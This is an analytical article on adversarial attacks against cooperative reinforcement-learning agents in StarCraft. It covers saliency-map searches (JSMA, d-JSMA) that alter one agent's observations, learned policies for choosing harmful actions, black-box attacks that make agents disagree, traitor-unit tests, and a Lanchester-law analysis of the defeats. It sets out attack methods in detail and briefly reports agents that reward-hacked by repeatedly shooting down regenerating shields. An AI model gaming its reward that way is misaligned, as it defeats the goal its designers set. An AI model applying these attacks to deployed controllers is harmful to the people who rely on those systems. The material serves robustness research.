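$$S[i] = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \ \text{ or } \ \displaystyle\sum_{j \ne t}\dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} > 0,\\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\Bigl|\displaystyle\sum_{j \ne t}\dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\Bigr| & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

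An input scores above zero only if increasing it raises the target output and lowers the sum of the others. The attack increases the highest-scoring input by a fixed step $\theta$, recomputes the scores, and repeats until the network outputs the target or the attack reaches its limit on changes. On images of handwritten digits, a version of JSMA made the network output the chosen wrong digit in 97.1% of attempts. Successful attempts changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels.

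In StarCraft, few features can pass both tests. In Lin and colleagues' heat map of the gradients at one moment of a battle, the Q-values of different actions often respond similarly to the same feature. The largest gradient is for the victim's own health. This makes sense because a Q-value estimates future reward, and a healthy Stalker improves the team's prospects whatever it does next. Raising the health entry increases the Q-value of the target action, but it also increases the Q-values of the other actions.

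A classifier's final probabilities add up to 1, so when the target's probability rises, the total of the others must fall. Q-values have no fixed sum, so the target's value can rise without the others falling. The digit attack took its gradients from the layer before the probabilities, where the values also have no fixed sum, and very few single pixels passed the test there too.

The heat map may exaggerate the problem, though. It covers five available actions, the number a unit has when it can stop or walk in any direction but has no enemy in range. If the map shows such a moment, the actions should have similar gradients, since walking north or south for half a second makes little difference to the battle. In the middle of a fight, the values of shooting and retreating could respond quite differently to the same feature.

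### Scoring features in pairs

The digit attack got around the problem by searching for pairs of pixels, because one pixel can make up for a flaw in the other. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, set out separate versions of this attack for increasing features and for decreasing them. Lin and colleagues combined the two directions in one score. For features $i$ and $j$, let

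$$A_{ij} = \frac{\partial Q_t}{\partial x_i} + \frac{\partial Q_t}{\partial x_j}, \qquad B_{ij} = \sum_{k \ne t}\left(\frac{\partial Q_k}{\partial x_i} + \frac{\partial Q_k}{\partial x_j}\right).$$

$A_{ij}$ is the rate at which the target's Q-value changes when both features rise together, and $B_{ij}$ is the same rate for the sum of the other actions' Q-values. The score and the direction of the change are

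$$S[i,j] = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A_{ij}B_{ij} > 0,\\ -A_{ij}B_{ij} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad d_{ij} = \mathrm{sign}(A_{ij}).$$

The attack takes the pair with the highest score and moves both features by the step size $\theta$:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + d_{ij}\,\theta, \qquad x_j \leftarrow x_j + d_{ij}\,\theta.$$

A pair of features scores zero if raising both moves the target and the rest in the same direction. If $A_{ij}$ is negative and $B_{ij}$ is positive, the attack lowers both features, which raises the target and lowers the rest.

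Here is an example with invented gradients:

| Features raised | Rate for the target action | Rate for the sum of the others | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 alone | +0.6 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Feature 2 alone | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Both together | +0.4 | −0.5 | 0.20 |

Neither feature works alone. Increasing feature 1 raises the Q-values of the target action and the others, and increasing feature 2 lowers them all. Decreasing feature 2 doesn't help, because it raises the others four times as fast as the target. When both features increase, the target's Q-value rises at a rate of 0.4 and the sum of the others falls at a rate of 0.5, so the pair's score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Increasing both by 0.1 raises the target's Q-value by about 0.04 and lowers the sum of the others by about 0.05.

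A high-scoring step can still leave the target further from being chosen, because the target has to overtake the highest-valued rival and the score includes only the sum of the rivals' values. Suppose a step raises the target's value by 0.04 and changes the values of four rivals by +0.05, −0.03, −0.03 and −0.04. The rivals' sum falls by 0.05, as in the table, but if the rival that gained 0.05 is the victim's preferred action, its lead over the target grows by 0.01. The search recomputes the gradients after every step and may correct this later, but the score does not guarantee progress.

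The rule also moves both features in the same direction, which rules out some useful changes. Suppose one feature has rates of +0.9 for the target and +1.0 for the rest, and another has +0.4 and +1.2. Raising the first and lowering the second would give +0.5 for the target and −0.2 for the rest, which is what the attacker wants. The rule gives this pair a score of zero because raising both features raises the rest as well as the target. This probably weakens the attack only a little, since 96 features form 4,560 pairs and another suitable pair is likely to exist. Lin and colleagues point out that larger groups of features could make the search more effective but would take much longer to score. There are 142,880 groups of three.

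### The full search, with a rising step size

Lin and colleagues found that no fixed $\theta$ worked well and that a large step did not always beat a small one. They suspect that the gradients change sharply between nearby points. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* gives a simple example of such a change, a toy network with two inputs. Moving one input from 0.37 to 0.43 raises the output from 0.11 to 0.95, but the same input has almost no effect over most of its range. A large step can skip such a narrow region. If the target action ranks first only while a feature is between 0.2 and 0.4 above its true value, a step of 0.5 will miss that range, but steps of 0.1 will land in it.

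Their answer was d-JSMA, in which the "d" stands for dynamic. At every step of the battle, it works as follows:

1. Start from the true observation, with a low value of $\theta$.
2. Compute the gradient of each available action's Q-value with respect to every feature.
3. Score all pairs of features and take the pair with the highest score.
4. Move both features by $\theta$ in the direction that raises the target's Q-value.
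5. Run the victim's network on the altered observation. If the target action now ranks first, stop and give this observation to the victim.
6. Otherwise, go back to stage 2, up to a maximum number of iterations.
7. If the target still doesn't rank first, raise $\theta$ and try again, until $\theta$ reaches its maximum.

The attack uses large steps only where small ones have failed, so an easy target requires little change to the observation. The update rule starts from the true observation, so each retry presumably discards the changes from the failed attempt.

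The search treats all 96 features as continuous, although some should only be 0 or 1, such as the entries that record whether a teammate is visible and, most likely, those that give the agent's last action and its label. Changing the label could have a large effect. If the agents share one set of weights, as they usually do on SMAC, a false label might make the Stalker's network act as if it controlled a Zealot. But the attack does not seem to need changes to the binary features. When Lin and colleagues perturbed only the continuous features, they saw no major difference in performance.

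### What the step size does to the win rate

Lin and colleagues ran 100 battles for each combination of step size and target rule. OWR is OW with a penalty on targets that look hard to induce.

| Method | Step size $\theta$ | Local worst | OW | OWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 0.1 | 2% | 83% | 81% |
| JSMA | 0.5 | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| JSMA | 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| d-JSMA | rising | 0% | 0% | 0% |

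The figures are the team's win rates, so low numbers mean a strong attack. "JSMA" here means the pairwise method with a fixed step. At a step size of 0.1, the team nearly always loses to local worst, the simpler rule, while the two learned policies barely reduce its win rate, even though they did the most harm when they controlled the victim directly.

Small steps limit which target actions the search can reach. Suppose each iteration at a step size of 0.1 closes the Q-value gap between the target and the preferred action by 0.05, and the search stops after 20 iterations. It can then reach only targets whose Q-value is within 1.0 of the preferred action's. At a step size of 0.5, the limit would be about 5, provided that the gradients stayed roughly the same. OW does not account for this limit. When the search fails, the victim is likely to keep fighting much as it did before, and the team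 wins.

The gap in Q-values can't be the whole explanation, because local worst always picks the action with the largest gap and still succeeds at a step size of 0.1. OWR's penalty is supposed to keep the gap small, yet OWR did no better than OW at this step size. The difference between 81% and 83% could easily be chance over 100 games.

The timing of failed searches may matter more. OW and OWR learned in battles where the victim always took the action the attacker chose. If the search fails in the opening steps, the victim stays with its team and fights, and the attacker's network must then choose targets in situations it rarely met in training. Local worst can recover more easily because it picks each target from the victim's current Q-values and doesn't depend on earlier successes.

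Some Q-values may also be easier to change than others. If the lowest-valued action is very sensitive to a few features, a small change in them could raise its value above the others despite the large gap. Results at larger step sizes give this some support. Lin and colleagues report that d-JSMA with OWR reached its targets slightly less often than fixed-step JSMA with local worst, although it did more harm overall. They did not test either explanation. Recording the gap, the gradients and the outcome of each search would help distinguish them.

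At step sizes of 0.5 and above, the win rates don't distinguish the methods, because even zero wins in 100 battles is consistent with a true win rate of up to about 3%. The results in the table are therefore no reason to prefer the rising step to a fixed step of 0.9, which also held the team to zero wins under all three rules.

The reasons to prefer d-JSMA are its effect on the average reward and the size of the changes it needs. With OWR targets, it lowered the average reward by 10.62 points, compared with 10.43 for a fixed step of 0.9. This difference is small, and some of it may be due to chance. Letting OWR control the victim directly lowered the reward by 10.65 points, so attacking through the observation was almost as effective.

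### Actions that are unavailable

SMAC supplies its list of available actions separately from the observation, and the code example in WhiRL's published software for the benchmark, *SMAC*, fetches the two with different commands. An attacker who changes only the observation therefore leaves the list intact. The victim still can't shoot at a false enemy that the attacker inserts at close range. It can still attack a real enemy in range that the attacker erases from the observation, although the victim's network may no longer give that action a high value.

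The list also affects the search, because the target action has to outrank only the actions available at that moment. When all the enemies are out of range, the Q-values of the five attack actions don't affect the victim's choice. A search that counted them among the "other actions" would waste computation on lowering their Q-values, and might reject a good pair of features because changing them raised the value of an action the victim could not take. Lin and colleagues' heat map contains only available actions, which suggests that their saliency score leaves out the rest.

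Lin and colleagues' attacker cannot falsify the list of available actions. An attacker who could would hardly need adversarial examples, because he could mark the target action as the only one available and the victim would take it whatever its network computed.

### False observations in the victim's memory

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* describes JSMA for feedforward networks, in which information passes from input to output without loops. Huang and colleagues also attacked feedforward agents. A QMIX agent on SMAC has a memory. In Samvelyan and colleagues' implementation it consists of 64 numbers, which the network updates at every step:

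$$h_t = g(x_t, h_{t-1}), \qquad Q_t = f(h_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the memory after that step, and $Q_t$ is the list of Q-values. For a single step, the attacker can treat the old memory $h_{t-1}$ as fixed. The Q-values are then a function of the input alone, so d-JSMA works without any change.

The false observation alters $h_t$, which the network uses to compute its Q-values at the next step. An attacker who computes gradients on his own copy of the network therefore has to feed that copy the same false observations that the victim received. If he feeds it the true ones, the copy's $h_t$ will differ from the victim's, and a change that works on the copy may fail on the victim.

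An agent's memory could make the attack easier or harder. A Stalker that has seen false observations for several seconds might keep walking away after the attacker stops. An attacker could exploit this by choosing changes that make later steps easier, but d-JSMA stops at the first altered observation that makes the agent take the current target action. Memory can also protect an agent, because true observations from earlier steps can outweigh a false one. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* found that single agents with a recurrent memory can be more robust to altered observations. That protection is probably weaker on 2s3z, where the attacker alters observations throughout the battle, so the agent's memory soon holds few true ones.

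The victim probably relies on its memory more on some maps than on others. Samvelyan and colleagues trained QMIX teams with and without memory. They found it unnecessary on 3s5z, where each side has three Stalkers and five Zealots, but crucial on 3s_vs_5z, where three Stalkers have to keep retreating from five Zealots while shooting at them. The 2s3z map is a smaller version of 3s5z, so its agents may make little use of memory, and false observations might have longer-lasting effects on a map like 3s_vs_5z.

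One of Lin and colleagues' results could be a sign that altered observations have lasting effects through the victim's memory. Local worst lowered the team's reward by 9.78 points when it altered observations with a fixed step of 0.9, but by only 9.48 when it controlled the victim directly. Altered observations corrupt the victim's memory of the battlefield and so change which action has the lowest Q-value later on, while direct control leaves that memory accurate. The difference is only 0.3 points, however, and could easily be chance. Lin and colleagues did not attack a team without memory, or switch the attack off partway through a battle to see how long its effects lasted.

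## How large the changes are and what the attacker must know

A change to a photograph counts as small if people looking at it don't notice it. Nobody looks at a StarCraft agent's list of 96 numbers, so "small" has to mean something else here. Lin and colleagues measured each change to the victim's observation by its L1 norm. Many other attacks limit the L-infinity norm instead. For a true observation $x$ and an altered one $\tilde{x}$,

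$$\lVert \tilde{x}-x \rVert_1 = \sum_i |\tilde{x}_i - x_i|, \qquad \lVert \tilde{x}-x \rVert_\infty = \max_i |\tilde{x}_i - x_i|.$$

The L1 norm adds up the changes to all the inputs, while the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one input.

### Average size and spread

The last column of this table divides each average L1 norm by the 96 inputs.

| Attack | Reward lost | Average L1 norm | Average per input |
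|---|---|---|---|
| d-JSMA with OWR | 10.62 | 8.33 | 0.087 |
| d-JSMA with OW | 10.54 | 9.01 | 0.094 |
| JSMA (step 0.9) with local worst | 9.78 | 6.34 | 0.066 |
| JSMA (step 0.9) with OW | 10.42 | 9.62 | 0.100 |
| JSMA (step 0.9) with OWR | 10.43 | 9.80 | 0.102 |
| it-FGSM with local worst | 8.36 | 20.37 | 0.212 |

Local worst with a fixed step of 0.9 made the smallest average change to the observation, 24% smaller than that of d-JSMA with OWR, and the team still lost all 100 battles. The larger changes made by d-JSMA with OWR lowered the team's reward by another 0.84 points. On this evidence, an attacker who only wants the team to lose would have little reason to train a policy for choosing targets.

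OWR's penalty is meant to favor target actions that need smaller changes. With the rising step size, OWR's average is 0.68 below OW's, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that the penalty works. With the fixed step, however, OWR's average is 0.18 above OW's. The rising step has a more consistent effect, reducing the average by 15% for OWR and 6% for OW.

Lin and colleagues also plotted the distribution of change sizes. d-JSMA with OWR has the highest peak near zero, and above an L1 norm of 5 it has a lower density than d-JSMA with OW. Both generally make a larger share of small changes than the fixed-step attacks. One plot extends to an L1 norm of 70, which suggests that some steps needed far larger changes than average. An average would not show this spread. For example, if 80% of steps needed a change of 3 and 20% needed 30, the average would be 8.4, although no step needed a change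 close to that size.

### What a total of 8.33 allows

If each of the 96 inputs can range from −1 to 1, the largest possible L1 norm of a change is 192, and 8.33 is 4.3% of that. This percentage probably understates the change, because only the 18 relative coordinates in SMAC's observation on 2s3z need negative values. If the other 78 inputs range from 0 to 1, the largest possible norm is 114, and 8.33 is 7.3% of that.

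If the total change of 8.33 were spread evenly, each input would move by 0.087. A distance of 1 stands for the sight range of 9, so an enemy would seem about 0.8 units nearer or farther away, and a unit at half health would seem to have 41% or 59%. But d-JSMA concentrates its changes on a few inputs. Each iteration moves two inputs by the step size $\theta$, which adds at most $2\theta$ to the L1 norm. A fixed step of 0.9 can make a unit at full health look almost dead, and each iteration then adds at most 1.8. The average of 6.34 for local worst corresponds to about three and a half such iterations, or seven inputs moved by 0.9 each if none moved twice.

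A total change of 8.33 is even enough to delete an enemy from the victim's observation. Suppose an enemy Stalker with full health and shield stands 4.5 units away. Its eight entries in the observation might be 1 (in shooting range), 0.5 (distance), 0.3 and 0.4 (coordinates), 1 (health), 1 (shield), and 1 and 0 (type). Setting them all to zero, as SMAC does when a unit dies, takes a total change of 5.2, which leaves the attacker 3.1 for other changes.

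A tight L-infinity limit prevents an attacker from changing any one input by much, even if the total change is large. A limit of $\epsilon$ on each of 96 inputs allows an L1 norm of at most $96\epsilon$, which is 4.8 for $\epsilon = 0.05$ and 9.6 for $\epsilon = 0.1$. The second total exceeds 8.33, but the attacker can still only make an enemy at full health appear to have 90% health.

The choice of norm can reverse the order of the attacks. By L1 norm, it-FGSM made by far the largest changes. But it moves nearly all the inputs by similar amounts, so its average L1 norm of 20.37 is compatible with a largest single change of little more than 0.21. A single iteration of JSMA at a step of 0.9 changes an input by more than four times as much. Lin and colleagues' changes are therefore moderate in total but often large for the inputs they affect, and it is misleading to call them small without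 naming the norm.

### Which inputs the search can change

Lin and colleagues refer readers to the SMAC paper for the features, so the division of the 96 inputs into 80 for the observation, 11 for the last action and 5 for the agent's label is an inference, but the evidence for it is good. In *QMIX* (2018), the first paper on the method, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues feed each agent's network the agent's current observation and last action. Samvelyan and colleagues add the label and leave out some optional features, such as the last actions of visible teammates. Including those actions would add 44 inputs on this map, bringing the total well above 96.

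According to *GHQ* (2023), a paper on SMAC teams with mixed unit types, every number that SMAC supplies is either a quantity scaled to a fixed range or part of a one-hot list, which has a single 1 and otherwise zeros. Counting the yes-or-no entries with the one-hot lists gives this division of the 96 inputs:

| Part of the input | Continuous | Discrete |
|---|---|---|
| Open directions | 0 | 4 |
| Five enemies | 25 | 15 |
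| Four teammates | 20 | 12 |
| Own unit | 2 | 2 |
| Last action | 0 | 11 |
| Agent's label | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 47 | 49 |

If this count is right, more than half of the inputs should only be 0 or 1. The main experiments treated all 96 as continuous, so the search could produce observations in which a unit was 60% Stalker or the victim had just taken half an action. The attack worked about as well when Lin and colleagues perturbed only the 47 continuous features, although these form only 1,081 pairs, compared with 4,560 for all 96 inputs. They gave no figures for this test, so the attack may have needed larger changes.

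The result also suggests that an attacker needs access only to an agent's incoming sensor data, not to its software. The software fills in the 16 inputs for the agent's last action and label, and the attacker apparently doesn't need to alter those.

### Observations that no battle could produce

An altered observation can be unrealistic even if the attack leaves the discrete inputs alone, because the continuous inputs depend on one another. An enemy at coordinates 0.3 and 0.4 is at a distance of 0.5. If the search raises the first coordinate to 0.8, the distance should become 0.89, so leaving it at 0.5 makes the observation contradictory. An enemy that is out of sight has all its entries at zero, so adding health to it creates a unit with no type at the victim's exact position.

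Some sequences of observations are impossible too. A Stalker's shield grows back but its health does not, and neither army on 2s3z has a healer, so a unit's health cannot rise from 0.2 to 0.9 in half a second. The update rule that Lin and colleagues print also does not keep the inputs within their range, so two upward moves of 0.9 would take a health entry from 0.5 to 2.3.

None of this protects the victim, because its network computes Q-values for any list of numbers. Impossible observations may be easier to exploit, because the network never saw them in training and its outputs for them are unreliable. An attacker who kept the observation consistent would have to make larger changes. In the example above, changing the distance to match the altered coordinate raises the total change from 0.5 to 0.89.

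An attacker doesn't need that consistency if he can rewrite the data between a sensor and the controller, because he can then send any numbers he likes. If he has to fool the sensor itself, with a decoy for example, he can only cause readings that the sensor can produce. Lin and colleagues' results apply to the first case and provide little evidence about the second.

### What each step of the attack requires

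Lin and colleagues describe the choice of a target action as needing only black-box access, because the attacker can learn from battles without looking inside any network. The search for an altered observation needs white-box access. The requirements also vary with the rule for choosing targets:

| Part of the attack | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Local worst | The victim's Q-values |
| OW | Many practice battles in which he controls the victim, with its observations and the team's reward |
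| OWR | The same as OW, plus the victim's Q-values |
| d-JSMA | The parameters of the victim's network, its observation at every step, and the ability to replace that observation |

OWR is labeled "black-box", but the attacker needs more than the victim's chosen actions, because the penalty depends on the gap between two of the victim's Q-values. The practice battles may be a greater obstacle. In StarCraft, the attacker can run them in a simulator with copies of the four teammates. Someone attacking a city's traffic lights would have to obtain a simulator and the other controllers' policies, or practice on real traffic, where people would probably notice.

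In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) list Lin and colleagues' attack among those that need access to the policy, observations, actions, rewards and environment. They argue that attackers often can't realistically obtain a deployed system's weights, and that obtaining them would itself be a successful attack because the weights are valuable property.

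An attacker with that much access might also be able to choose the victim's actions directly, which does slightly more damage. Altering observations makes sense mainly if the attacker has a copy of the network but can change only the real one's inputs, or wants the victim's software to look untouched if inspected.

### Doing without the victim's gradients

Lin and colleagues suggest two ways to replace the gradients, without testing either. One is finite differences, which means changing an input slightly and watching how the outputs respond. For input $i$ and action $k$,

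$$\frac{\partial Q_k}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{Q_k(x + h e_i) - Q_k(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $h$ is a small number and $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. If raising the victim's own health by 0.01 moves the value of walking west from 2.800 to 2.809, and lowering it by 0.01 gives 2.791, the estimated gradient is 0.9.

Two runs of the network are enough to estimate how quickly each action's Q-value changes with one input, so 96 inputs take 192 runs. A search with five iterations would take 960 runs for one step of the battle. That is manageable if the attacker has a copy of the network that he can run but not inspect. It would not work on the live victim, which receives one observation per step and updates its memory each time. The copy also has to output Q-values, because if it gave only the chosen action, the estimated gradient would nearly always be zero.

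The other substitute is a replica, a network that the attacker trains to behave like the victim. The attacker computes gradients on the replica and relies on transferability, the tendency of an input that fools one network to fool another with the same task. Andam and colleagues distinguish two ways to build a replica. The attacker can train a new agent from scratch, which requires the training environment, or imitate the victim, which requires either records of its observations and actions or the ability to query it. A targeted attack probably needs a more accurate replica than an untargeted one, because the altered observation has to make the real victim take one particular action. Chen and colleagues later built an attack that uses such replicas.

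### Making agents see different battles

Andam and colleagues asked how much damage an attacker can do without access to the agents' policies or a replica of them. Their attacker can read the agents' observations and add small changes to them, but knows nothing about the agents' actions, rewards or weights and can't use the training environment. Unlike Lin and colleagues' attacker, this one normally alters the observations of every agent on the team.

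Agents who share a task need to agree about what they see. Suppose two enemies have 40% and 45% health, and the team shoots the weaker one. If one agent sees the first enemy at 50% while another sees it correctly, they shoot different enemies and lose the benefit of focus fire. The false reading is off by only 10 percentage points, and neither agent has to do anything that looks strange.

Their main method, the Align attack, first records observations while the team plays normally. It then trains a network $f$ to predict each agent's observation $o_i$ from those of all its teammates, $o_{-i}$. The prediction error, averaged over $n$ agents, serves as a measure of disagreement:

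$$J(o) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert f(o_{-i}) - o_i \rVert^2.$$

During the attack, the attacker follows the gradient of this error to find the changes $\delta$ that maximize it, without moving any single input by more than $\epsilon$. The gradients come from his own predictor, so he doesn't need the victims' networks. He relies on disagreement alone to cause harm and never chooses a harmful action.

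A second method, the Hadamard attack, adds $\epsilon$ to some inputs and subtracts it from others in a fixed pattern for each agent, so the attacker doesn't need to read the observations. With four inputs, three agents' patterns could be (+, +, +, +), (+, −, +, −) and (+, +, −, −). Any two of these agree on half of the inputs and disagree on the rest, which makes them orthogonal, or perpendicular. Exactly opposite patterns would separate two agents further, but three patterns can't all be opposites of one another.

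Andam and colleagues tested both methods on 22 tasks, with perturbation limits of 0.03 to 0.2 on StarCraft. They trained teams with QMIX and with MAPPO, a method that adjusts the agents' policies directly, and their main results are for MAPPO. They ran 50 battles or games per setting and averaged the middle half of the returns to exclude outliers. The six StarCraft maps did not include 2s3z. The closest was protoss_5_vs_5, on which each side has five Protoss units, the race that includes Stalkers and Zealots.

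The Align attack worked consistently on all six maps, including one with 27 allied units. The Hadamard attack did little better than random noise on several maps, though it matched or beat Align on many tasks in two other benchmarks, where agents gather food on a grid or fetch shelves in a warehouse. Align needed only 1,000 recorded steps, and using up to 100,000 did not visibly improve it. In one food-gathering task, Align made games last 139% longer at $\epsilon = 0.2$, a kind of damage that counting wins and losses would not measure.

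These attackers know much less than Lin and colleagues' attacker, but they change more. An observation on protoss_5_vs_5 has 92 numbers, so a limit of 0.1 on each number allows a change with an L1 norm of up to 9.2 per agent and 46 for the team. Align also has to read the whole team's observations, and its performance held up best when it altered those of at least half the agents. Lin and colleagues had in mind an intruder who controls only one node of a system, and such an intruder could not carry out the full Align attack.

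Andam and colleagues also used the predictor to choose which agents to attack. They picked the agents whose observations it could predict best, on the theory that these agents cooperate most closely. Choosing targets for the Hadamard attack this way, instead of at random, cut the team's return by a further 6.3% of its normal value on average across the StarCraft tests. But in 7 of the 30 combinations of map, number of victims and $\epsilon$, attacking the chosen agents did less harm than attacking random ones. On protoss_5_vs_5, with two or three victims, the extra loss ranged from 1.4% to 10.1%.

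## Why misleading one unit loses the battle

With one Stalker misled, the 2s3z team lost every battle but kept almost half of its reward, because SMAC also rewards damage done in lost battles.

### What a reward of 9.4 means in damage

In StarCraft II, a Stalker has 80 health and 80 shield, and a Zealot has 100 and 50. The enemy army on 2s3z therefore has 2 × 160 + 3 × 150 = 770 points. With the bonuses for five kills and the win, a perfect battle earns 1,020 points before SMAC scales the total to 20, so one point of reward equals 51 of the original points.

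| Part of the reward | Points before scaling | Reward in a perfect battle | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | 770 | 15.1 | 9.1 |
| Kills | 50 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Win | 200 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Total | 1,020 | 20 | 9.4 |

Lin and colleagues did not report kills, so the last column assumes 1.34 per battle, a figure from a similar experiment described below. This implies that the team did about 466 points of damage, or 60% of what it needed. With no kills at all the share would be 62%, so the assumption makes little difference. The attack reduced the team's reward by 10.6 points, about 6 because the team did less damage and nearly 4 because it lost the bonus for winning.

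Shields complicate the conversion because they regenerate, so a team can earn reward for removing the same points again. In *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a team of three Stalkers learned to beat five Zealots almost every time. Later in training, its reward rose quickly while its win rate fell, apparently because it had learned to keep enemies alive and shoot their shields down repeatedly. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar account from one of SMAC's creators, and a later patch closed the loophole.

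Regrown shields add very little to the reward in normal play on 2s3z. The unattacked team won 499 of 500 battles with an average reward of 20.00. The single defeat must have lowered that average by about 0.02, so regrown shields can have raised it by only about 0.02, or one shield point per battle. But the enemy may have more time to recover when the team is losing, so the 60% is an upper limit on how much of the enemy army was missing at the end.

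### What the misled Stalker does

Lin and colleagues also watched replays. Under local worst and QMIX worst, the Stalker walks out of the enemy's sight and stays there, even after the other four units have died. The team then loses when time runs out, although the Stalker is still alive.

Hiding may be easy because the enemy army follows a script. The master's thesis *Starcraft II "Lite" Environment For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Research* (Michalski, 2022) presents an imitation of SMAC in which the enemy units march towards a fixed point near where the allied units start. If SMAC's script works similarly, a Stalker that moves off to one side will probably meet no enemies.

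Under the trained policies, OW and OWR, the Stalker also leaves at once and hides. When its team is nearly beaten, it walks towards the enemy. Once the enemy can see it, it usually backs away, and the enemy kills it. In some battles it lures teammates along. When Lin and colleagues altered the Stalker's observations instead of controlling it directly, it behaved in much the same way. It occasionally took an action the attacker had not chosen, but the attack soon returned it to the intended behavior.

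The early departure makes sense for the attacker, because the four remaining units then face a full-strength enemy army from the first shot. The return is harder to explain, because SMAC's reward ignores the team's own deaths, so the attacker gains nothing obvious when the Stalker dies. It may be an accident of training. Once the rest of the team is dead, hiding and dying earn the same reward, so the policy has no incentive to prefer either.

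### A traitor on two maps

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* and counted deaths on both sides. In the "action test" of their test suite, MARLSafe, a hostile policy controls one unit, the "traitor", while the other units keep their trained policies. They trained the traitor by reinforcement learning, as Lin and colleagues trained OW, but rewarded it for damage and deaths on its own team as well as penalizing it for damage to the enemy.

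MARLSafe's "state test" alters observations instead, using the plain fast gradient sign method with a step of 0.05, apparently on every agent in the team. A third test corrupts the rewards during training.

Guo and colleagues tested teams trained with QMIX and with MAPPO on two maps. On 2s3z, the traitor was a Stalker. They made the other map, 11m, by adding an allied unit to SMAC's 10m_vs_11m, so eleven Marines fight eleven. Each row below summarizes 32 battles.

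| Map and method | Test | Win rate | Reward | Own units dead | Enemies dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z, QMIX | None | 96.88% | 19.74 | 0.84 | 4.94 |
| | State | 9.38% | 11.85 | 4.72 | 1.69 |
| | Action | 0% | 10.07 | 4.97 | 1.34 |
| 2s3z, MAPPO | None | 100% | 20.00 | 0.84 | 5.00 |
| | State | 65.62% | 17.91 | 3.34 | 4.25 |
| | Action | 0% | 11.59 | 5.00 | 2.13 |
| 11m, QMIX | None | 100% | 20.00 | 2.00 | 11.00 |
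| | State | 0% | 9.76 | 10.94 | 5.53 |
| | Action | 6.25% | 9.88 | 10.69 | 4.81 |
| 11m, MAPPO | None | 100% | 20.00 | 2.81 | 11.00 |
| | State | 31.25% | 14.62 | 9.69 | 8.66 |
| | Action | 0% | 10.53 | 11.00 | 6.31 |

The result for QMIX on 2s3z closely matches what Lin and colleagues found when they controlled the Stalker with OW, which was no wins and a reward of about 10. MAPPO teams lost every battle too, so the weakness isn't specific to QMIX. But zero wins in only 32 battles is consistent with a true win rate of up to about 9%.

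The traitor also behaved in a familiar way, hiding behind its team while the others fought, then walking forward and dying quickly once they were all dead. Its move forward is easy to explain in this experiment, because the traitor was rewarded for deaths on its own side.

In the state test on 2s3z, MAPPO teams won 21 of 32 battles and QMIX teams won 3 of 32. (The paper's text gives win rates below 15% for both methods, which contradicts its own figures for MAPPO.) The agents' networks have the same structure under both methods, so Guo and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from training. In the replays, the agents kept fighting but no longer cooperated well. Small disturbances to the observations harmed MAPPO teams less than one thoroughly hostile member did.

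Guo and colleagues take QMIX's two wins against the traitor on 11m as a sign that it is more robust to this attack than MAPPO. This is weak evidence, because if the two methods were equally robust, both wins would still go to the same method about half the time.

### Is the lost firepower enough?

The simplest explanation for these defeats is that four units are fighting five. Lanchester's square law, an old model of combat between forces that shoot at each other, can be used to check this roughly, though it is crude for such small armies. None of the papers includes this calculation.

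Let $A$ be the number of allied units still fighting and $B$ the number of enemies. Each allied unit kills enemies at rate $\alpha$, and each enemy kills allied units at rate $\beta$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\beta B, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -\alpha A.$$

It follows that $\alpha A^2 - \beta B^2$ stays constant throughout the battle. With $s = \alpha/\beta$ for the allied team's skill advantage, starting numbers $A_0$ and $B_0$, and final numbers $A_1$ and $B_1$,

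$$s\,(A_0^2 - A_1^2) = B_0^2 - B_1^2.$$

The allied team wins if $sA_0^2$ is greater than $B_0^2$. Team size is squared because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more units.

If the two sides are equally skilled ($s = 1$) and four units fight five until all four are dead, the enemy has $\sqrt{25 - 16} = 3$ units left, so the four have killed two. Guo and colleagues' teams killed 1.34 enemies with QMIX and 2.13 with MAPPO. Taken alone, these figures suggest that the missing Stalker accounts for the whole defeat.

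But the trained teams are normally far better than their opponents. On 2s3z they killed all five enemies and lost only 0.84 units, which leaves 4.16. The law then gives $s = 25/(25 - 4.16^2) \approx 3.25$. Four units with that advantage should still beat five, because $3.25 \times 16 = 52$ is more than 25, and about 2.9 of the four should survive. The same calculation for 11m gives a similar picture:

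| | 2s3z, QMIX | 2s3z, MAPPO | 11m, QMIX | 11m, MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage implied by normal losses | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Advantage needed to win with one unit fewer | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Enemies killed, predicted at equal skill | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Enemies killed, observed | 1.34 | 2.13 | 4.81 | 6.31 |

In all four cases, the remaining units seem to fight about as well as the scripted enemy or somewhat worse. Losing one unit would explain a modest rise in casualties, but not why the others stop playing well.

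This conclusion is shaky for 2s3z, because counting deaths ignores damage to the survivors. If the 4.16 survivors of a normal battle had lost more than 28% of their health and shields on average, the advantage measured by health instead of number of units would be below 1.56, and the model would predict defeat. Guo and colleagues do not report how healthy the survivors were. The model also treats all units as equal, but a Stalker might be worth more than a fifth of the team because it can shoot over its teammates' heads.

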